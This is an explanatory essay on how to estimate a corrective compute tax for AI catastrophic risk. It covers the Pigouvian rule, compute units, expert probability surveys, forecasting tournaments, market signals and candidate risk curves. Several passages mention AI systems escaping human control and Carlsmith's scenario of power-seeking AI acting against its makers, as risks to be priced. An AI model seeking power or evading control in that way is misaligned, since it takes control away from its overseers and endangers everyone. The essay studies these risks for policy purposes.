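# Estimating the catastrophic-risk cost of a unit of AI compute

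## What a corrective tax on AI compute has to measure

A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, is a charge on an activity that harms people who have no part in it. It is named after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who made the case for it in 1920, and the best-known example is a carbon tax. In recent years economists, legislators and people worried about AI have discussed a similar tax on compute, the quantity of computation that companies use to train and run AI systems. One possible reason is catastrophic risk, the probability that AI leads to harm on the scale of mass death or worse, for instance because a system escapes human control or helps somebody build a biological weapon. If extra compute raises that probability, every purchase imposes a small risk on the rest of the world that the buyer doesn't pay for. The correct tax would equal the money value of that risk.

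### The Pigouvian rule

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not included in its price. Pigou wrote about one example, industrial smoke, and proposed adding the missing cost to the price. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper on possible AI taxes, that he did not yet use the word "externality".

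Suppose a dye works can make up to five tonnes a day, and its smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The first tonne earns the owner $100, the second $80, the third $60, the fourth $40 and the fifth $20. Each tonne costs the neighbours $50 in laundry. With no tax the owner makes all five and earns $300, while the neighbours lose $250. The last two tonnes are a bad bargain for the town, since they bring in $60 and do $100 of damage. A tax of $50 a tonne makes the owner stop at three. Earnings before tax fall to $240 and damage falls to $150, so the town as a whole is $90 ahead instead of $50, and no other output does better. (The $150 of tax only moves from the owner to the government, so it drops out of the sum.)

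The government needed to know only the damage per tonne, not what the owner earned on it. The economist Brian Albrecht gives the same rule in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, that a tax should equal the marginal external cost, and adds that an activity with external benefits calls for a subsidy.

A corrective tax should equal the marginal damage at the best level of output, which can differ from the average damage. Marginal damage is the extra harm from one more unit, and average damage is total harm divided by total units. In the dye works example they are equal because every tonne does the same harm. If the five tonnes instead did $10, $30, $50, $70 and $90 of damage in turn, three tonnes would still be the best output, but the average damage at that point would be only $30. With a tax of $30, the dye works would still make the fourth tonne, because it earns $40, even though it does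 $70 of harm. A tax of $50, the damage from the third tonne, would make the fourth unprofitable.

### From soot to probability

With a catastrophe, the harm from one more unit is a change in the odds of something that may never happen. Write V for the money value of the catastrophe, P for its probability over some stated period, and C for the world's compute. The expected harm is V × P, and the Pigouvian rate is the amount by which one more unit of compute raises it:

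**rate = V × dP/dC**

The term dP/dC is the change in the probability of catastrophe caused by one more unit of compute. If, to use invented figures, a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm (V) and an extra million hours of chip time raises its probability by one in a billion, the expected harm is $100,000, and the tax is ten cents an hour. If the increase is actually one in a hundred million, the tax is a dollar an hour. The tax is proportional to both V and dP/dC, so a tenfold error in dP/dC makes the tax wrong by a factor of ten, even if V is known exactly.

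Experts usually estimate total risk, which yields only the average damage per hour of chip time. If the world in the invented example uses 100 billion hours of chip time over the period and faces a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the average damage is V × P/C, or $10 an hour, a hundred times the marginal figure. The marginal damage divided by the average is the risk elasticity, the percentage change in catastrophic risk caused by a one percent change in compute. In this example it is 0.01. A government can set a Pigouvian rate by dividing total harm by total compute only if risk rises in strict proportion to compute, with an elasticity of 1.

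Strictly, V should exclude harm to the buyer and seller, who are inside the transaction, but they are so few among eight billion people that the correction is too small to matter. For the value of each life, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use. Catastrophes vary in size, so in principle one calculates V × dP/dC for each kind and adds the results. C is the world's total compute, so it does not change if one company cancels an order and the same chips go to a rival.

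### Units of compute

The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) The largest training runs take more than 10^26 FLOP.

A chip-hour is one hour's use of a standard AI accelerator, the specialised processor that runs AI systems. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that peak, so a chip-hour delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes around 70 million chip-hours, or about a month on 100,000 chips.

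Companies use compute for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model whenever someone asks it a question or gives it a task. The same chips can often do both. Either use could matter for catastrophic risk, because training creates new capabilities and the amount of inference compute determines how many copies of the model run and for how long.

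A tax per chip is based on the amount of hardware sold. The government would collect it once, at the sale or the border, from a small number of sellers, which makes it the easiest of the three to run. But the tax is the same for a chip that runs constantly as for one that sits in a warehouse, and after the purchase it no longer affects how much anyone uses the chip. Ten cents a chip-hour over five years of constant use comes to about $4,400 a chip, which is double what the tax should be for a chip that runs half the time.

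A tax per chip-hour is based on time, which is how cloud companies already bill for computing power, so records exist. Because chips differ in speed, the law would need a conversion table. Without one, the owner of a chip four times as fast as an H100 would pay a quarter as much tax per operation as the owner of an H100. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the time a rented chip is idle.

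A tax per FLOP would be charged on the arithmetic itself, which is closest to what people mean by compute. But the arithmetic happens inside the machine, so the tax office would have to rely on the owner's report or on counters in the hardware. Operations also differ in precision, so somebody would have to decide how many 4-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation, and companies would then arrange their calculations to owe less tax under that rule.

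None of these bases separates training from inference. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models, falls mainly on inference. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers study such a tax as a response to AI's economic risks. It is a poor fit for catastrophic risk because, as Faivre and Cen observe, it misses the training that produces new models. A tax on purchases of data-centre compute reaches both training and inference, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres unless the law also counted internal use. Internal use has no sale price, so the tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit.

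A tax rate based on V × dP/dC has to be an amount per unit of compute. If it were a percentage of the price, the tax on each FLOP would halve whenever the price of computation halved, and there is no reason to think the danger would halve too. Faivre and Cen think a percentage may be more natural for rented compute, since it follows the market value of what the customer gets, but that reasoning does not apply to catastrophic risk.

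### The comparison with carbon

The closest thing to such a rate in use is the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Researchers estimate it by running a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with a small extra pulse of emissions. They trace the effects on temperatures, harvests, deaths and other outcomes, discount the later damage, and take the difference between the two runs. A similar exercise for compute would add a million chip-hours to a forecast of AI development and estimate the change in the probability of catastrophe. Economists disagree widely about the carbon figure, mostly over the discount rate and the damage from high temperatures, but they have a physical theory of how emissions warm the planet and a long temperature record to test it against. There is no record of AI catastrophes against which to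 test the compute estimate.

A carbon tax can charge every emitter the same rate because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does much the same damage wherever it is emitted. James Lester, commenting on a tax proposal on an effective altruism website, used this to argue that the carbon comparison fails for existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, so together they should pay a thousand times as much. But the first company to train a new generation of model extends what AI can do, and the companies that follow with similar models add somewhat less risk.

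The argument is a sound objection to a single flat rate, but it is compatible with the Pigouvian rule, which would charge more for the leader's compute than for the followers'. "Somewhat less" could also still be substantial, because a follower may give a dangerous capability to many more people or push the leader to hurry. The argument does show that dP/dC has no single value, because it depends on who uses the chip and for what, whereas a tonne of carbon does roughly the same damage whoever emits it.

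Compute may be more like water than carbon for tax purposes. Faivre and Cen point out that using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so a uniform tax on data centres' water use charges some too much and others too little. A uniform tax on compute would have the same defect because some units of compute add more catastrophic risk than others, and nobody knows which units those are.

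A FLOP will be the same operation in 2040, just as a tonne of carbon dioxide will be the same quantity of gas, but it will probably yield more capability than it does now. This is because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, mention this as a problem for revenue, since the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. The problem is worse for a corrective tax, because the danger may stay the same or grow while the taxable quantity falls. A rate that was right in one year would then be too low the next.

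### Catastrophe as an externality

Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk in their list of AI's potential externalities, alongside electricity prices, lost jobs, misinformation and several others. They mean severe and irreversible damage, through loss of control of AI systems or through misuse such as the development of bioweapons. They list it because companies keep the gains from building the most advanced models, while the risk spreads over everyone else, including people not yet born. The capabilities, the probability and the expected harm make up most of the formula's inputs, but Faivre and Cen call them "inherently speculative" because low-probability events are hard to quantify before they happen.

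They also argue that the possibility of catastrophe harms society even if the catastrophe never comes, through fear and what people do in response. These costs are real, and some of them, such as spending on precautions, may be easier to measure than the risk itself. But they differ from the risk because they depend on how dangerous people believe AI to be. A tax based on them would rise with a false alarm and stay at zero for a danger nobody had noticed.

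Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on excess or windfall profits may suit the risks of large models, though they concede that these taxes do not price any particular harm at the margin. They are wary of tying liability to a threshold of training compute, because developers would restructure to stay just below it. That is a fair objection to a cutoff, but it does not apply to a charge on every unit of compute. They also advise charging the upstream activity directly when harm arises in production and is hard to reverse. On that advice, compute looks like a better tax base than profit, but no one can yet supply the rate.

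Andrew Leigh (2026), in *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, calls extinction "the ultimate market failure". Most of the people with the most at stake are unborn, so they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Survival is also a global public good. A country that pays to reduce the risk also protects countries that don't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Companies earn money from more capable systems, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to their rivals and to later generations. Leigh adds that the true risk is uncertain and that politicians get little credit for disasters that do not happen. The point about the unborn matters only to those who give weight to future lives. The other points hold without it, since the eight billion people alive today also bear the risk without being party to the transactions that create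 it.

Leigh treats the probability of extinction as depending on two stocks: dangerous capability, A, which raises it, and defensive capacity, D, which lowers it. Compute can add to both, because researchers use it to build stronger systems and also to test and monitor them. Carried over to the formula, that gives

**dP/dC = (∂P/∂A × dA/dC) + (∂P/∂D × dD/dC)**

If compute adds to both stocks, the first product is positive and the second is negative. Counting only the first would overstate the tax, and the sum of the two could in principle be negative. Leigh does not propose a tax. The lecture ends with priorities for government, one of which is to ask how any technology that could end our species affects the risk of extinction.

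### The compute taxes on offer in 2026

Most of the people who proposed AI taxes in 2026 did so for reasons other than catastrophic risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from Vanderbilt University, includes a cloud computing tax, a computer equipment tax and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Its summary says the taxes are meant to raise revenue, make companies pay their share, charge data centres for what they cost their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check power, but doesn't mention catastrophic risk. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) has a section on taxing AI's externalities, which covers job losses, the use of tokens and energy.

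Individual proposals also focus on automation and tax revenue. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes the economist Simon Johnson, with whom it disagrees, as calling a compute tax a sensible lever "to slow down automation". Bayesian Investor's blog post *Compute Tax* (2026) recommends a temporary tax to cover a sudden fall in tax receipts if AI throws many people out of work. In Congress, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, similarly gives the advocates' motives as slowing AI's rise and protecting the tax base. An exception is *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum that aims to reduce existential risk by slowing progress towards general AI, but it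 would tax training data instead of compute.

Faivre and Cen, Wamhoff and colleagues, and Gordon and Patel do not give a dollar rate per chip, chip-hour or FLOP calculated from the expected harm of a catastrophe. Somebody may have tried to calculate one in a blog post or a draft bill, but no such estimate is prominent in the main debate.

A tax meant only to raise revenue does not require an estimate of the catastrophic harm from a unit of compute, because a legislature can decide how much money it wants and set the rate to match. But a government cannot expect a rate chosen that way to correct the harm as well. Gordon and Patel explain that the two aims conflict because a tax high enough to cut AI use sharply also shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

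## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't estimate P, the probability in the tax formula, by counting past cases and have to rely on judgement. They have collected judgements through surveys and forecasting tournaments, and a few have sought a firmer basis by multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack or by inferring the risk from bond prices. Published estimates for this century range from a fraction of a percent to well over 10 percent, partly because people were answering different questions.

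### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024), which reports answers collected in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey had three versions of a question about extinction, and no respondent saw more than one.

For the general version of the question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. Another 655 estimated the probability of this happening within the next 100 years, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The remaining 661 estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4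 percent.

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the general one, although it should be lower, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction. The same pattern appeared in a smaller survey in 2022. Each question went to different people, so no one contradicted themselves, but specifying a mechanism seems to have made extinction feel more likely. The general question also has no time limit, which makes its answers hard to use for a tax that needs a probability over a stated period.

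Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. That is normal for a large expert survey, but those who replied may have been more or less worried than the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of respondents can matter. It reports a mean of 50.5 percent among audience members who answered nearly the same question before an event at Harvard University. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

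Individual experts' estimates differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 percent, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. Field's own survey found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. It also found that opinion falls into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, so averaging the two may produce an estimate that hardly anyone holds.

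### Tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more considered answers. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

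Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12 percent probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent. For extinction, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Four months of argument did not close the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since the outcome would not embarrass anyone for decades.

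It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The organisers couldn't score forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median estimate of 3 percent for catastrophe, but that was only five people. Hadshar also warns that superforecasters may predict each other well because they are a small circle who talk to each other a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

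Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* raised two doubts about the experts. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Also, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters.

In a more troubling side experiment, the organisers gave college graduates examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, and the graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, replying to the commenters, thought that experts with settled views would change their estimates much less. That seems likely, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change their estimates by a factor of hundreds.

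The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the May and June 2026 wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters kept the 10 percent death threshold but gave separate answers for two futures. If AI progress is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates for those years are 1, 5 and 10 percent. To get one value of P from these, a government must also estimate how likely each future is. If it treated the two as equally likely and ignored anything in between, P for 2100 would be 6 percent.

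*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates from 272 experts consulted in late 2025. Following the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and answered again. They estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. The mean estimate was 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12 percent.

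The threshold explains much of this. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, which is a hundred times the financial threshold. Multiplying P from this study by V from an estimate of human extinction would give a meaningless result.

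Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 24 estimates. Eighteen of the risks were estimated at 10 percent or more. If these were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. But one disaster could count under several risks, so the combined probability might be little higher than the largest single estimate.

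*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports two other frequently cited estimates. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is one in six for all causes, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. Ord's figure covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential and runs to 2120, as Hadshar notes, so it isn't directly comparable with the Metaculus figure.

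| Source | Who answered | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% median, 14.4% mean |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 12% median |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2.13% median |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% median |
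| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% median |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% mean |

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. In Hadshar's summary, Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that can plan and act strategically, and an 80 percent chance that there are then strong incentives to use it. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a 65 percent chance that some of these systems seek power in ways that cause harm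 on the order of a trillion dollars. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of all four is their product, about 14 percent.

Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but small disagreements about each step compound. The overall probability would be 28 percent if every step were a fifth more likely, and under 6 percent if every step were a fifth less likely.

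Cyberattacks are a better subject for this method, because they happen all the time and leave records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, each as a product of four quantities:

**expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The total is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs by 20 percent, attempts per gang by 25 percent, the success rate from 5 to 7 percent and the damage per success by 10 percent, the total rises to $231 million, although no single change is dramatic. The success rate is itself a product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack.

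Murray and colleagues first estimated each quantity without AI, from threat reports and past cases. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system able to complete particular tasks on two standard tests of hacking skill. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. A language model playing five different experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI.

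The size of the increase in risk is much less certain than its direction. The human experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but differed widely over the number of attackers and the damage, which have no upper limit. For the ransomware scenario, their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

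Unlike the surveys, the method directly gives the expected damage needed to set a tax, with V and P already multiplied, and shows how that damage changes as AI gets more capable. But it covers ordinary crime, and yearly ransomware losses are of little use for estimating the chance of mass death. The same method would work for an engineered pandemic, by multiplying the number of would-be attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds in making and releasing a pathogen, and the deaths per release. However, the starting values are hard to estimate because no engineered pandemic has ever killed a large part of humanity. Tournament superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.8 percent, without separating out AI's contribution.

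### Interest rates as a signal

Investors have money at stake, so their beliefs might be better evidence than a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed looking at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Their starting point is a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

**r = ρ + g/σ**

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1 percent, σ at 1 and g at 1 percent, the interest rate is 2 percent. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 30 percent a year, the interest rate would be 31 percent, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save.

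Extinction risk has a similar effect. People have less reason to save for years they may not live to see, so the risk acts as extra discounting and adds to ρ. An extinction risk of 1 percent a year would raise the real rate by about one percentage point. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

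Using interest rates to estimate P has several problems. Expectations of faster growth and of extinction both raise rates, so a one-point rise could reflect either. The effect of extinction risk would also be small, since Jones's benchmark of a 1 percent risk over a decade would add only a tenth of a percentage point. The prospect of a disaster with survivors can lower rates, because people who fear being poor have a reason to save more.

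The prediction about growth is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which modeled growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

Andrews and Farboodi tried to avoid some of these problems by studying bond yields in the weeks around the release of new AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that their results imply the releases of 2023 and 2024 cut the yearly probability of "bliss or doom" by a total of 3 percentage points. It would be odd if better AI had made both extremes less likely. Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases, including models that anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the combined effect was roughly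 zero. On this evidence, we can't estimate P from bond prices.

### From a century to a year

The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 covers many years of computing, while a tax applies to compute used now. To compare forecasts with different end dates, one can convert each to an annual hazard, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already.

Call the hazard h and suppose that it is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. That must equal 1 − P, so

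**h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)**

The tournament experts' estimate of 12 percent by 2100 covers 78 years from the end of 2022, which gives a hazard of about 0.16 percent a year (1 − 0.88^(1/78)). Dividing 12 percent by 78 gives nearly the same result, 0.15 percent, but this shortcut is less accurate at higher probabilities. A 50 percent risk over ten years is a hazard of 6.7 percent a year, while simple division gives 5 percent. Dividing the whole 12 percent by a single year's chip-hours would be a far bigger mistake, overstating the average damage per chip-hour more than seventyfold.

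The forecasters don't think the hazard is constant. They gave figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so the same calculation works for each period. The experts' chance of no catastrophe falls from 99.65 percent by the end of 2030 to 95 percent by the end of 2050. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 95.3 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe in those 20 years, or a hazard of 0.24 percent a year.

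| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.04% a year | 0.24% a year | 0.15% a year |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

These figures are rough, because the median forecaster for 2030 may not be the same person as the median forecaster for 2050. Still, the near-term estimates vary by a factor of about 180, compared with about seven in the last column. A tax based on the hazard over the next few years would depend heavily on which row the government believed. It would also miss part of the harm, because a model trained this year could still be dangerous in ten years.

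### Averaging forecasts that disagree

Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 20 percent. The arithmetic mean is 7.0 percent. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 1.3 percent. The median is 1 percent. With everything else the same, a tax based on the arithmetic mean would be more than five times as high as one based on the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts, while a very low forecast can sharply reduce the geometric mean. If the most worried forecaster goes from 20 to 40 percent, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles, to 13.7 percent, but the geometric mean rises only to 1.6 percent. If the least worried forecaster goes from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.27 percent. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

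Sources differ in how they combine individual estimates. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, has pooled its members' estimates by geometric mean. The tournament's organisers report medians, and Saeri and colleagues report arithmetic means. Murray and colleagues draw each simulated outcome from one expert picked at random, which for a simple probability is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean. In the 2023 researcher survey, the same responses give a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

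There is a decent case for using the arithmetic mean to set a tax on expected harm. If a government thinks each of the three forecasters is equally likely to be right, it should act on the simple average of their probabilities. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making noisy guesses at the same number and tend to miss by a multiple, so that a guess ten times too high is as common as one ten times too low. Nobody knows which description fits AI risk better. With the arithmetic mean, the highest estimate also largely determines the tax, which is a concern because a change of wording can alter answers so much.

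### Level and slope

The tax depends on dP/dC, the change in the probability of catastrophe (P) per additional unit of compute (C). Agreement on P would not settle the tax, because the same P is compatible with almost any value of dP/dC.

The right tax on compute depends on how much additional compute raises the risk of catastrophe, not on the total risk. In a hypothetical world where dangerous models already exist and anyone can copy and run them, the risk is 10 percent whether the world uses 100 billion chip-hours or 101 billion, so the right tax is zero. In another world, the risk is only 1 percent at 100 billion chip-hours but 1.01 percent at 101 billion. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, the extra billion chip-hours in the second world do $10 billion of expected damage, so the right tax is $10 per chip-hour.

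Jones needed more than a 1 percent risk estimate to calculate how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Jones also had to assume how much the risk falls as safety spending rises, and used an elasticity of at least 0.01 because it seemed plausible. A compute tax needs a similar estimate of how much the risk changes with the number of chips.

The 2026 panel comes closest to estimating how the risk changes with compute. Its experts put the risk by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress, but the two futures could differ in algorithms, investment and government policy as well as in compute. To calculate a tax from that difference of eight percentage points, one would need to estimate how many chip-hours separate the two futures and how much of the extra risk comes from the chips.

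## How catastrophic risk might change with compute

Nobody has observed how the probability of an AI catastrophe changes as the world's compute grows, so dP/dC is the hardest part of the tax to estimate. But one can assume a curve relating probability to compute and calculate the resulting tax. In the hypothetical world where 100 billion chip-hours carry a 1 percent risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the average expected damage is $10 per chip-hour, but the marginal damage could be a fraction of a cent or more than a thousand dollars, depending on the curve.

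### Four curves through the same point

The simplest assumption is that risk is proportional to compute:

**P = kC, so dP/dC = k**

Here k is one in ten trillion per chip-hour and the tax is $10, however much compute the world uses. This would be about right if every hour of running an AI system carried the same small, independent chance of disaster. (Strictly, the line bends as P gets large, because the same world can't be destroyed twice.)

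Under a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points:

**P = a + b ln C, so dP/dC = b/C**

If a tenfold increase in compute adds one percentage point of risk, b is about 0.0043 and the tax is $4.34 per chip-hour. When the world uses a trillion chip-hours, the tax falls to 43 cents. The tax per chip-hour is inversely proportional to compute, so the government collects $434 billion in both cases. The curve can't hold at every level of compute, because in this example it gives zero risk at 10 billion chip-hours and negative risk below that.

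A power law raises compute to a fixed exponent:

**P = kC^α, so dP/dC = αP/C**

P/C is the average risk per chip-hour, so the marginal damage is always the average times α, the risk elasticity. If α is 0.5, the tax is $5 and falls as compute grows, while if α is 1.5, it is $15 and rises. An exponent α above 1 would make sense if, say, a million copies of a system could do together what a thousand could not.

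An S-shaped curve suits a danger that appears only once AI passes some threshold, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen:

**P = L / (1 + (C₀/C)^s), so dP/dC = (s/C) × P × (1 − P/L)**

L is the highest level the risk can reach, C₀ is the compute at which the risk reaches half of L, and s sets how steeply it rises. Suppose L is 2 percent, C₀ is 100 billion chip-hours and s is 4. At a tenth of C₀, the tax is 8 cents because AI is still far below the threshold. At C₀, it is $20. At ten times C₀, it is less than a tenth of a cent because the dangerous ability already exists and more compute adds little risk. A steeper curve makes the peak in the tax higher and narrower. With s at 40, the tax at C₀ would be $200.

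| Tax per chip-hour if the world uses | 10 billion chip-hours | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Logarithmic, one point per tenfold | $43 | $4.34 | $0.43 |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | $16 | $5 | $1.58 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | $4.74 | $15 | $47 |
| S-shaped, s = 4 | $0.08 | $20 | $0.0008 |

All five rows have the same 1 percent risk at 100 billion chip-hours, but the taxes in that column differ by a factor of about five. After a tenfold increase in compute, they differ by a factor of nearly 60,000.

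### Risk at the frontier

Lester, who objected to the comparison with carbon, had a different relationship in mind. Risk depends mainly on the most powerful model so far, and the world's total compute matters much less. In its purest form, with M for the compute in the largest training run to date and g for whatever function links it to risk, this gives:

**P = g(M), so dP/dC = g′(M) for compute that extends the record, and 0 for the rest**

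Suppose the largest run so far took 70 million chip-hours, and doubling the record adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. A company that trains a model with 140 million chip-hours then does $100 billion of expected harm, all of it from the second half of the run, averaging about $1,430 per chip-hour. Everyone else's compute should go untaxed. Lester himself claims only that followers add somewhat less risk than the leader. If matching the record did a tenth as much harm as setting it, the follower's last 70 million chip-hours should be taxed about $143 each.

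Lester was replying to the 2023 proposal for a tax on training data. Its basic formula was:

**fee = γ × N × B − cap, or zero if that is negative**

N is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. B is the size of the training data in bytes, γ is a price that varies with the type of data, and the cap exempts small models. A company that continues training an existing model pays the difference between the new version's fee and the old one's. The proposal's illustrative γ makes the fee $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. With the same γ and no cap, the fee for a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents.

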